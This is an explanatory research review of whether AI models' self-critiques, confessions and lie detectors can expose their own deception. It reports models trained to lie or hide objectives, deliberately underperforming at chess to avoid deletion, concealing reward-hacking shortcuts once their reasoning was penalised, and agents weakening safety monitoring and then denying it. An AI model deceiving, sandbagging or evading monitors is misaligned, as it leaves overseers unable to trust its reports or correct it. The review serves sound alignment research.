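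Developers may not want to deploy a model they have trained to make mistakes. Li and colleagues therefore also had an ordinary GPT-4.1 do the tasks, then gave the transcripts to the trained model, which answered the questions as if it had done the work. The trained model detected hidden objectives almost as well as when it had done the tasks itself, but it revealed fewer details and the cover stories misled it more often. It still did much better than the ordinary model.

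### Lies built into the model

Models that lie because of their training are a harder test than models that were only told to lie. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, by Wang and colleagues in Marks's group. They used 32 models with different forms of dishonesty, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*. Marks says they measured the effect of honesty training in five settings, three of which involved models they had explicitly trained to lie.

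In the simplest case, researchers train a model to lie about one subject, train it to be honest about unrelated subjects, and then test whether it still lies about the first. Honesty training raised the average share of honest answers from 27% to 52%, removing about a third of the dishonest answers. Adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised the share to 65%, removing about half in total. This is a real improvement, given that the training examples were unrelated to the lies, but the models still lied too often for a developer to take a denial at face value.

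Accounts of this training differ. Marks describes examples in which a model reports its own deceptive behaviour, while the *AI Safety at the Frontier* summary describes honest answers to prompts that encourage lying. Casademunt and colleagues adapted the training data for their own study and used both kinds of example. The difference matters because a model can learn to lie less without becoming more likely to admit a lie it has already told.

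Wang and colleagues also tried several ways to build the honest-only channel that Marks hopes for. In one, they trained the model to write in an unusual style inside the channel, so that it would treat the channel as separate from the assistant. In another, they trained the assistant to lie about the same questions that the model answered truthfully in the channel. Neither worked better than making the assistant more honest in general and then asking it to reply in the marked format.

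Asking a model to classify its own statements as true or false worked fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.82. Using an honesty-trained version of the model as the judge raised this to 0.88. At that level, the judge would still rank the truthful statement as more suspicious in about 12% of randomly chosen pairs of one truthful and one false statement. More elaborate methods, including some that checked the model's activations for signs of lying, did worse than simply asking.

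One difficulty with all such tests is that a model may come to believe the falsehoods its training rewards. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that existing models of this kind often fail the requirement that they verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. A model that believes its false statement is not lying when it denies deception, so counting the denial as a lie would make models seem less candid than they are.

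### Falsehoods that nobody planted for the test

Casademunt and colleagues studied censored Chinese models, which avoid part of this problem because their occasional correct answers show that they contain the correct information. The researchers asked two Qwen models 90 questions on 12 subjects and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts collected from an uncensored model and checked with another.

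The researchers tried to get a confession by asking the model whether it had made "any factually inaccurate or biased statements" in its last response. The larger model, Qwen3-32B, usually answered this well, but it wrongly flagged truthful answers more often than when it judged the same answers as another model's work. The smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

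The smaller model may have been sincere when it confessed to giving a truthful account of the Tiananmen Square protests, because such an account might count as biased by the standards that censorship training teaches. The researchers also left out answers that their measures could not clearly classify as truthful or untruthful, which probably made the task easier than it would be in ordinary use.

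General honesty training made the smaller model slightly better at classifying its answers but did not help the larger one. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the training may have made the models more willing to confess in general, which would narrow the gap between their responses to truthful and false answers. Training can therefore make a model reveal many more facts without making its confessions a more reliable sign that it has lied.

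Some of the most effective ways of getting the truth did not ask the model to be honest. In one, the researchers removed the usual chat format and had the model continue a document that contrasted the answers of a "Chinese AI" and an "Unbiased AI". The model wrote the truthful answer as part of the document. In another, they put 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the question they wanted answered. Both methods also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

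However, conversations unrelated to truthfulness produced much of the same improvement. Casademunt and colleagues conclude that some of these methods work by making it harder for the model to hide information. That may be enough for an investigator who wants the facts, but it would not make the model candid the next time someone asked it an ordinary question. None of the methods they tried removed every false answer.

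These models had also learned to hide information about particular subjects, and they showed no sign of a wider goal that confessing would defeat. Their denials show that a model can fail to be candid without scheming, but they provide little evidence of how a scheming model would respond to the same treatment.

### More honest, or only more thorough?

OpenAI's confession training seems to offer more direct evidence, because it rewards models for reporting their own misconduct. After this training, models confessed somewhat more often in OpenAI's tests. Marks questioned whether the models had become more honest, and debated this publicly with Boaz Barak and Gabe Wu of OpenAI.

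Marks mainly objected that the tests tempted models to misbehave but did not clearly give them a reason to lie about it afterwards. Barak agreed that OpenAI had not chosen the tests to provoke dishonest confessions, and that GPT-5-Thinking already confessed quite well before the training. OpenAI's researchers had examined the trained model's inaccurate confessions and found none in which it had deliberately left something out.

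That result would fit the hopeful view that a model usually confesses if it understands what it did. But when Marks asked for the same analysis of the untrained model, Wu reported that this model had not deliberately left anything out either. If the model was not hiding its misconduct before training, the training cannot have improved its confessions by making it stop hiding things.

Marks at first suspected that the model had only learned what its grader rewarded. Wu explained that the training grader judged a confession's overall accuracy, while the final tests used a different prompt about a specific kind of misconduct. In a test of deliberate underperformance, for example, the grader checked whether the confession suggested that the model had answered problems incorrectly. A model could not pass just by repeating what the training grader had rewarded, and Marks withdrew the objection.

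Wu raised a subtler version of it, though. The training grader tended to prefer longer confessions, and a longer confession contains more statements that another grader might read as an admission. Suppose each statement in a report has a 2% chance of looking like an admission of some fault that the model did not commit. If these chances are independent, the probability that a report with n statements contains at least one apparent admission is

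1 − 0.98ⁿ

This is about 10% for five statements and 33% for 20. Real statements are not independent, but false confessions should still become more common as reports get longer. OpenAI saw a slight rise in false confessions on some of its tests.

Marks's best guess was that training had made the model more thorough, and perhaps more inclined to say yes. Wu thought this might be right but did not rule out that the model had also become more honest, and argued that for most purposes trying harder to find the correct answer is close to being more honest. That argument is reasonable when the model has overlooked an instruction, but less reassuring when it has a secret, because it can be thorough about everything else and still hide the secret.

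Wu pointed to the letter-writing experiment as a better example. Nobody had trained the model to lie there, yet it learned to cheat, and its confessions still became more accurate. Marks was not convinced that confession training caused the improvement. Based on unpublished experiments with a model that had learned to cheat at coding, Marks weakly expected confessions to improve even without such training, perhaps because a model that has learned to cheat is better at recognising cheating. OpenAI's researchers disagreed, but they had not run the obvious test, which is to repeat the experiment without confession training.

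Marks suggested two other tests. The first is to use a situation where a model without confession training gives dishonest confessions, so that there is dishonesty for the training to remove. The second is to ask for the confession as an ordinary reply to a user, to find out whether the separate format helps. Barak was more interested in expanding confession training until its effect became clear.

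Until someone runs these comparisons, the experiments by Li and by Wang are better evidence that training can make models more candid, because their models had demonstrably lied beforehand. The confession results are more relevant to ordinary use, where much of the misconduct may be careless and a more thorough report is useful in itself.

### A false denial at OpenAI

Questioning also works only if someone thinks to ask, so Lee and colleagues trained agents to flag their own covert acts as they committed them.

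In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies that agent's model as GPT-6 Astra and says the agent lied to the human programmer it was working for.

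This was a much more capable model than o1, and it was doing a real coding job. We can't tell from the denial alone why the agent gave it. The agent may have lied to escape monitoring, or only to get the programmer to accept its work. But it might also have weakened the monitoring while doing another task, without noticing, and then answered sincerely.

If the agent mentioned the monitoring in its written reasoning before the denial, that might help to separate these explanations. OpenAI could also rerun the conversation from just before the programmer's question, wording the question in different ways, to see whether the agent ever answered correctly. A correct answer would show that the agent had the information, but its false answer could still have been a careless mistake. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation and had not determined whether its agents had followed their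 instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

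## Does the answer depend on how the model is asked?

A model's denial is weaker evidence if the model would have admitted the same thing when asked slightly differently. Khullar and colleagues asked models to judge the same action at different points in a conversation. They found that a model often rates an action as safer or more correct when the layout of the conversation implies that the model took it, an effect they call self-attribution bias.

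### The same patch in three places

The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one test, a model received a bug report from a real software project, wrote a patch to fix the bug, and then rated how likely the patch was to be correct. The researchers checked these ratings against the results of the project's own tests. They chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, which made broken patches more likely.

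The researchers kept the patch the same and changed where it appeared. In one version, the user pasted it into a new conversation without saying who had written it. In another, it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

| Where the patch appeared | AUROC | Broken patches caught (illustrative) |
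|---|---:|---:|
| Pasted into a fresh conversation | 0.99 | 83% |
| In the model's earlier reply | 0.92 | 37% |
| In the same reply as the rating | 0.89 | 28% |

The AUROC here measures how well the ratings separate working patches from broken ones. The last column is a calculation, not a measurement. It assumes that the ratings of working and broken patches follow bell curves of equal width, and that the developer lets the check reject 1% of working patches. Then

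share caught = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(0.99))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. Real ratings may not follow such curves, but the example shows how much a drop from 0.99 to 0.89 can matter when false alarms have to be rare.

The models mainly raised their ratings of broken patches. Ratings of working patches rose less, perhaps because they had less room to rise.

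In a second test, Khullar and colleagues hid comments in the project's files, disguised as notes from its maintainers, that encouraged insecure code. They kept only the patches that followed this advice, then asked a model whether the project should accept them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own work.

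In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 could forward confidential documents to outsiders. It sometimes rated the risk of these leaks at 9 or 10 out of 10 when it judged them in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the same leaks appeared as its own actions. Reversals this large were uncommon, and reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

The researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated insecure code, and found no consistent effect on the bias. In some cases, longer reasoning did weaken it. They suggest this is because the conversation then looks less like one the model would have produced, since it lacks the hidden reasoning behind the patch.

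A scheming model would also judge its own bad actions leniently, but Khullar and colleagues think these models were very unlikely to be scheming. A lenient self-review is therefore poor evidence of a hidden goal, and even if developers ruled out scheming, a self-check could still approve dangerous work.

### Why "you wrote this" makes little difference

Telling a model who wrote a patch hardly changed its rating. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt attributed the patch to that model, to another model or to nobody. People, by contrast, judge their own arguments more strictly when they think a stranger made them.

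One possible reason is that a patch in the model's own turn is part of what the model has done in the conversation, while a sentence saying who wrote the patch only gives the model information about it. Developers train models to behave as consistent agents, and Khullar and colleagues suggest that this consistency distorts later judgements, just as committing to a decision can distort a person's. They have not found the mechanism inside the models.

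The bias often disappeared when the researchers put another model's patch in the same place, so the models must be responding to something in their own text, not just its position. Earlier research found that GPT-4 can recognise its own writing and that models prefer text they find predictable. However, the same patches received stricter ratings in a fresh conversation, so a preference for familiar text cannot be the whole explanation.

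This makes the bias easy to miss. Suppose a developer collects patches with known faults, presents each one as the model's earlier reply, and asks the model to rate it. Khullar and colleagues ran this kind of off-policy test and found an AUROC of 0.99, both in a later turn and in the same turn. A developer who relied on that figure would expect the self-check to work almost perfectly in deployment, but on the model's own patches the AUROC was 0.92 or 0.89.

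Results on supplied material can also mislead, even about whether a model judges its own work too harshly or too leniently. In a test with essays the models had not written, seven of the ten models judged an essay more harshly when the conversation attributed it to them, and Gemma 3 27B lowered its score by 2.4 points out of ten. But in a test with supplied computer actions, such as responding to scam emails, some models were still too lenient.

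The obvious remedy is to move the work into a fresh conversation. This takes more computation, because the model has to process the text again instead of reusing its earlier computation. It can also make deception harder to find. A fresh copy of the model can identify a broken or insecure patch from the patch alone. But if an agent chose a weak research method to mislead its supervisors, the written plan might look like an ordinary mistake to a copy without access to the original reasoning.

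Khullar and colleagues did not test whether the benefit of access to that reasoning outweighs the added leniency. Developers could ask both the original model and a fresh copy, then investigate any disagreement. An objection from only the fresh copy may mean that the original is judging itself too leniently. If only the original confesses, it may be drawing on information missing from the text, or the confession may be false.

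The tests were also short and simple. Real agents can work through hundreds of steps and often replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary. These results don't show whether these differences would strengthen or weaken the bias.

### "Did you lie?" and "did the AI lie?"

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, studied lies rather than faulty work. They built 12 settings meant to get models to say things they don't believe, and collected about 200,000 labelled examples. They asked a model a question neutrally to find out what it believed, then asked again under pressure. If the answers conflicted, another model, GPT-5, reviewed the full record and judged whether the second answer was a lie.

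In one setting, a chess-playing model reads in its instructions that developers will shut it down and delete it if its rating exceeds a limit. The model picks a poor move, then stands by it when the user asks whether it was the best available. In another, the model represents a drug company and blames a recall on faulty packaging when the real concern was contamination.

The researchers then showed models their own conversations and asked about the lies. Models of every size answered more accurately when asked whether the AI in the transcript had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may stay in character when questioned directly, and that asking about "the AI" lets it answer out of character.

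The two questions also differed in format. The simplest form of "Did you lie?" limited the model to a one-letter answer, while the question about the AI let it write an analysis and give a score from 1 to 100. Longer versions of both questions allowed some reasoning but still laid out the transcript differently. These differences may help explain why changing "you" to "the AI" seemed to matter here, when stated authorship hardly affected the ratings of patches. A cleaner test would change only those words and keep the format the same.

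Simply asking Qwen3-235B, the largest model tested, produced an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without special training. In some settings, however, the instructions openly told the model to lie, so anyone who read the whole conversation could have spotted the lie. Gemma 3 27B scored lower, from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the lie and the question.

Hopkins and colleagues therefore trained Gemma models to answer the question correctly, using about 5,000 examples from half of the lie types. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, barely better than asking an untrained model. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and neither further training nor a more varied set of lies closed the gap between the two halves.

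The training carried over mainly between lies that looked alike. A model that had learned to spot one kind of pretended inability involving ASCII text was also good at spotting deliberately bad chess. But training on factual lies did not help models spot lies told in a role, and training on other kinds of lies barely helped them spot deliberate underperformance. The models had apparently learned to recognize the surface features of lies in each setting without learning what makes something a lie.

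### Three explanations for the failure

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that the model has no access to how it reached its answer. In one setting, the model learns from earlier examples that a star marks the correct option. The researchers then put the star beside a wrong option. The model chooses it and gives a reason based on the subject, such as why a graph suits the data, without mentioning the star. If the process that writes the explanation has no information about the star's influence, the model is inventing a plausible reason, as the shoppers with the stockings did. Training it to call this a lie would then mean training it to report a fact it has no access to. This would also help to explain why the question about "the AI" worked better, because a model can answer it by reading the transcript, without introspecting.

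Some of the "lies" may have involved no plan to mislead, since a model that is unsure of an answer may drop it when the user disagrees. The researchers' own labels lend this some support. In the setting that tested whether models favour their own earlier statements, 46% of the labels proved unstable when GPT-5 checked them. A detector trained on such labels might only learn to recognise agreement.

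Finally, the pressure may have changed what the model believed. A model might hold a company spokesperson's beliefs while playing that role. Its two answers would then conflict without either being a lie, and the detector would learn to identify a change of role.

If the model has no access to its reasons, better labels won't help. If the labels are wrong, the experiment is weaker evidence of whether models can recognise their own lies, because the researchers trained the models partly on honest answers marked as dishonest. The labels were doubtful. GPT-5's review changed about a quarter of them, and on a sample of ten unfaithful explanations its labels matched a human annotator's only 70% of the time. Hopkins and colleagues did not test which of the three explanations is right, and all three could be partly true.

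The result also seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that self-report training carried over to hidden objectives. But their model could reread those objectives in its instructions. Gemma learned to answer by choosing between two letters, and was sometimes asked about influences it may not have been able to detect. Hopkins and colleagues accept that other kinds of training might generalise better.

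### Self-audits that rank models backwards

Comparing models' self-reports is also risky because models understand questions differently. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about an invented user, for example that the user was a software engineer, went rock climbing and had a cat. The models then did tasks such as choosing a birthday present or describing the user's home. They often made unsupported claims, such as that the user lived in a minimalist flat.

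In a later turn, each model listed the claims it had made about the user and classified the unfounded ones. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12 models, judged the same replies. A human annotator checked 400 claims and agreed with Claude Opus 4.7 95% of the time about which were unfounded.

| Model | Unfounded, by its own audit | Unfounded, by the outside judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
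| GPT-4o mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.2% | 35.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.60, where −1 would mean that the audits ranked the models in exactly the reverse of the judge's order. Qwen3-8B admitted the fewest unfounded claims, although it made the most.

With only 12 models, this result is very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship. The result also depends heavily on Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, without which the correlation is only about −0.33.

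Sun and colleagues think the models apply different standards. Lenient models call nearly every inference reasonable, while strict ones readily mark their own inferences as unfounded and may also write more carefully. Models are not always lenient towards their own work. Half of them reported at least six percentage points more unfounded claims than the judge did, even though the audit came in a later turn, where models had judged their own patches leniently.

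A model's audit was more useful for comparing that model's own replies. Sun and colleagues tested whether the audit could identify replies with more unfounded claims than the model usually made. The AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.83 across the 12 models and was above 0.75 for nine of them. A developer could therefore use the audit to decide which of a model's replies to check first, provided the threshold suits that model.

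The models also did much better when asked to list everything they could infer about the user, with the evidence for each inference. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the listed items incorrect. The models could evidently tell what the facts supported, but did not apply this knowledge when writing a dating profile or a letter of recommendation. These figures show that a low rate of admitted faults can reflect a lenient standard instead of good behaviour. An unfounded guess about someone's flat isn't a deceptive plan, so the figures do not measure how well models expose one.

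### When the check feeds back into training

So far the model has gained or lost nothing by its answer. Now suppose developers penalise it whenever it mentions a shortcut, meaning a way to score well without doing the task as intended. The average penalty per task is

share of tasks with a shortcut × share of those shortcuts mentioned × size of the penalty

Training can lower this by making the model take shortcuts less often or mention them less often. Halving either share reduces it by the same amount, so the formula doesn't favor honesty.

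Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. The model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

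If the 26% increase reflects a real rise in shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the scorer no longer had access to the model's reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them, although it comes from one small run and its comparison. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

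Training may make it easier for a model to hide its plans even without a direct penalty. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. A model with more control won't necessarily hide anything, but it could do so more easily if it had a reason to. Training against a check does sometimes work, though. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training with a lie detector can lead to either honesty or evasion, depending on the conditions.

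If developers penalise what a self-critique reveals, they put pressure on the model to conceal things, just as they do when they penalise its written reasoning. OpenAI rewards confessions separately to avoid this, but developers could unintentionally restore that pressure by training several versions of a model and releasing the one that confesses least, or by retraining a model until its confessions report no misbehaviour. Either procedure could select for a model that stays silent about its misbehaviour as easily as for one that behaves well.

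To tell these apart, developers need a measure of misconduct that does not depend on the model's admissions and is not used in training. Google detected the increase in silent shortcuts because it checked the model's solutions for them as well as its reasoning.

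## Does self-critique keep pace as models become more capable?

A developer who finds a self-check that works will soon need it to work on a more capable model. That model should be better at spotting faults, but its own faults will also be harder to spot. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues introduced a way to measure which effect is stronger. They trained models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise the summaries.

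Their method compares three numbers. G is the average quality of the model's answers. D is the average quality when the model writes N answers to each question and the researchers keep only the one it rates least likely to contain a flaw. C is the average quality when the researchers use critiques to choose the answer. The model critiques each answer, a person judges whether the critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer with the least serious flaw.

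If D is higher than G, the model can tell its better answers from its worse ones. If D is also higher than C, the model's private rating separates good answers from bad ones better than its written critiques do. This suggests that the model detects flaws that it leaves out of its critiques.

In an invented example with N = 2, a model answers 100 questions twice, and each answer has a 50% chance of being flawless. On average, both answers are flawless for 25 questions, both are flawed for another 25, and the remaining 50 have one of each. The choice between answers matters only for those 50 mixed pairs. Suppose the model's ratings pick the flawless answer in 90% of them. Its critiques identify a real flaw in only 40% of the flawed answers, and researchers choose at random when they don't. Using the critiques, the researchers then pick the flawless answer in 20 of the mixed pairs, and they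 pick it by chance in another 15.

| How the answer is chosen | Flawless, from pairs with no flaws | Flawless, from mixed pairs | Total per 100 questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| G: at random | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| D: by the model's rating | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| C: by the model's critiques | 25 | 35 | 60 |

More generally, if p is the share of answers that are flawless and a is the chance of picking the flawless answer from a mixed pair, the share of chosen answers that are flawless is

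p² + 2p(1 − p)a

In the example, the critiques deliver only half of the improvement that the model's own rating makes possible.

### Better critics, but no smaller gap

Saunders and colleagues tested five models of different ability. People found fault with more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries but fewer than 70% of the strongest models', and the faults in stronger models' summaries were harder to criticise. Stronger models still wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, so their ability to critique grew faster than the difficulty of the task.

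However, D was higher than C, and the gap stayed about the same as the models improved. Showing people eight critiques of each answer instead of one raised C, but C still seemed to be lower than D.

The researchers also used four artificial tasks on which a program could check every answer and every critique. In one, the model added two six-digit numbers, and a critique had to name a wrong digit and correct it. In another, called 3-SAT, the model had to find true-or-false values that satisfied a list of logical conditions, and a critique had to name a condition that the answer broke. The other two tasks were alphabetizing words and answering reading questions from a test set called RACE.

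D was higher than C on 3-SAT, but C was higher on the other three tasks, even though a model cannot voice more flaws than it knows about. This is possible because the checker throws out wrong critiques, so the model can guess at a flaw without being sure of it, while D relies on the model's judgement alone. Saunders and colleagues expect C's advantage to shrink in very large models, which should find it easy to predict whether a critique will pass.

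A positive gap can mislead too. People wrote some of the summaries in the training data, and a model might recognise the style of a writer who makes more mistakes. It would then rate that writer's summary as probably flawed without detecting any particular flaw. Similarly, a person can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but struggle to explain how.

The study had other weaknesses. People missed flaws in the summaries even though summaries are not very hard to judge, so the quality measurements were imperfect. The models learned only by imitating human examples, without reinforcement learning. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to believe that the improvement in critiques with scale was a fundamental trend.

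OpenAI later used reinforcement learning to train critics of computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, people hid bugs in programs and checked whether the critics found them. Larger critics missed fewer, but training made a bigger difference. By a rough extrapolation, an ordinary model would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to match the trained critic. The critics also invented bugs, and critiques that made more claims tended to contain more false ones. If training matters this much, the gap that was flat in 2022 may not stay flat.

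### What later studies found

Most later work compares D with G. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had models write 128 answers to each of several thousand mathematics problems, score the answers, and keep the best-scoring ones. If a is a model's accuracy on a problem before this selection and b is its accuracy afterwards, the relative gap is

(b − a) / (1 − a)

The relative gap is the share of the remaining errors that selection removes. Raising accuracy from 90% to 92% gives a relative gap of 0.2, while raising it from 50% to 55% gives 0.1. With some scoring methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model, although the difference b − a did not. The smallest models gained nothing from judging their own answers.

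Song and colleagues also had models judge each other's answers. A given judge improved results less when the model it judged was more capable. This supports the idea that a fixed monitor will fall behind as planners improve, so a critic has to improve along with the planner.

The gap between D and G can also close as models learn more. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could produce it, so a gap opened early in training, but it usually closed later. When the researchers changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well as the new. A model that can recognise a correct answer before it can produce one can therefore still accept two answers that contradict each other.

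Training can also teach a model to point out flaws in its own work. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one reply tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find the errors. They then trained the model with a reward based 76% on the proof and 24% on the accuracy of its self-assessment. The verifier scored the proof, so admitting a flaw did not lower that score.

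| | Model says the proof is correct | Model says the proof is badly flawed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct proof | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Badly flawed proof | 0.00 | 0.24 |

These figures depend on the verifier being right and the model describing the flaws accurately. A further check withheld the self-assessment reward if the model invented problems.

After this training, the proofs that the model rated highest were much better than its average proof. The verifier that judged this had also been used to train the model, so the two were likely to agree to some extent. But human experts graded the model's competition results, including its 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition where the best human score was 90. The model also usually identified the real faults in proofs it could not complete. Self-critique can therefore keep up even when a model outperforms the best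 human contestants, at least where a reliable verifier can reward accurate critiques.

The evidence from research mathematics is less encouraging. *QED* (2026) describes a system for proving open problems that at first used one model both to write proofs and to check them. The model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, even when it checked them in a separate conversation. The paper attributes this to the checker sharing the prover's habits of reasoning, which is a disadvantage of using the same weights for both jobs.

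*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence that models notice faults without mentioning them. Researchers inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning, and the models sometimes still reached the right answer without saying that they had found or corrected a mistake. The researchers identified an activation pattern that accompanied these silent recoveries. Strengthening or weakening it changed how well the models detected errors.

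Models sometimes mention a fault only when asked. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) describes hundreds of faulty questions that GPT-4 recognised as faulty when asked directly but otherwise answered without comment. *MMPCBench* (2026) tested newer models on flawed requests that combined text and images, and they raised no objection in about two-thirds of cases. Models of different sizes from the same family scored within 10 points of one another, while families could differ by more than 30. A model's readiness to point out faults seems to depend more on how its developer trains it than on its size.

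### Lies on instruction and lies from training

A flawed proof or summary is usually an honest mistake. The strongest recent evidence about deliberate falsehoods comes from Cooney and colleagues, who tested lie detectors on 31 open models ranging from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. Each model was told either to be honest or to lie when answering trivia questions. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

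They compared four detectors. One was another AI model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the tested model's reasoning and answer but not its instructions. Two were probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of lying in a model's activations. The first read the activations behind the answer, and the second read them as the model replied to "did you lie in the last message?" The last detector asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looked for a pattern in its replies that suggests lying.

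Each of these detectors can catch a lie that the model denies, so none of them is a self-critique. Researchers can therefore use them to study access separately from candour.

All four detectors worked better on more capable models. The rank correlation between a detector's accuracy and the model's score on a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Accuracy means balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged as lies, so random guessing scores 0.5.

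The trend has many exceptions. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model, and 0.78 on Gemma 3 27B, one of the least capable. The detector that read the reasoning scored only 0.53 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 and the two Gemma 3 models, which don't normally reason at length before answering. Part of its improvement on newer models may therefore come from those models writing out more of their reasoning.

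Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to lie about hidden behaviours. One deliberately made mistakes on mathematics questions in English but not in other languages. Others assumed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. To check that these models held the beliefs they denied, the researchers gave them tasks that depended on those beliefs but didn't ask about them directly. For example, they asked for a French translation of a sentence about visiting a bakery, because the French grammar depends on the speaker's gender.

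| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Reader of the reasoning | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.82 |

The figures for lies from training and lies on instruction are medians, except the last figure for lies on instruction, which is the range for the two models the researchers started from.

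The detector that read the models' reasoning kept much of its accuracy partly because of how the researchers designed the experiment. They had trained the models to reason openly about their secrets, and they discarded any case in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. A model that kept its secret out of its reasoning would be much harder for this detector to catch.

The other declines have more than one cause. The researchers used ordinary conversations to set each detector's threshold for calling something a lie. On the trained models, the probe on the answer still ranked lies above honest answers to some extent (AUROC 0.75), but its threshold no longer separated them. This probe and the unrelated-questions detector did no better than guessing when the researchers only instructed a model to hide the user's gender, so both apparently failed because the lie was of a new kind.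 The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in that test, so training is a more likely cause of its decline.

All 13 models came from two closely related 27-billion-parameter models, so the experiment cannot show whether trained lies become easier or harder to detect as models improve. Cooney and colleagues call this an open question.

They also found that Llama 3.3 70B, when asked about four hidden behaviours it did not have, confessed to them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. The Qwen models are less than half Llama's size but more capable. Their lower rates are encouraging, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

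### Does candour improve too?

There is less reason to expect models to become more honest as they become more capable. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compared what 27 models said under pressure with the beliefs they stated when asked neutrally. Models trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation +0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

The measurement may exaggerate the decline. It counts a lie only when a model contradicts a belief it holds consistently, and larger models held consistent beliefs more often, so more of their answers could count as lies. Some of the lies may also have been role-play. A model that lies under pressure may still admit it later. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its previous answer had been a lie, its replies matched their labels 83.6% of the time.

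Other studies give mixed evidence on whether more capable models are more honest. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models became more honest the longer they reasoned, even when honesty had negative consequences. If more capable models also reason for longer, they might be more honest. *DecepEval* (2026) measured how often agents deceived people when circumstances encouraged it. More capable models generally deceived less when using software tools but showed a slight tendency to deceive more when writing code. At similar levels of coding ability, Claude models deceived more than GPT models, so capability alone did not determine the rate.

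| Factor | What researchers measured | Trend as models improve |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Detecting lies that models tell on instruction | Easier |
| Access | Detecting lies that models learn in training | Unknown |
| Access or candour | Faults that a model's rating reflects but its critiques omit | No clear change |
| Candour | Honesty under pressure | Worse |
| Candour | Deception by agents when encouraged | Better with tools, perhaps worse in coding |

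Access therefore has a better record than candour of keeping pace with capability. Introspection adapters also work better in larger models, which supports this, although even advanced models have been poor at predicting their own behaviour. None of the candour measurements covers how readily a more capable model admits its own deceptive plan, which matters most here.

### When one factor rises and another falls

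Self-critique exposes a plan only if access, candour and verification all succeed, so an improvement in one can hide a decline in another. The following figures are invented.

| | Access | Candour | Verification | Plans exposed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Current model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 73% |
| More capable, equally candid | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 80% |
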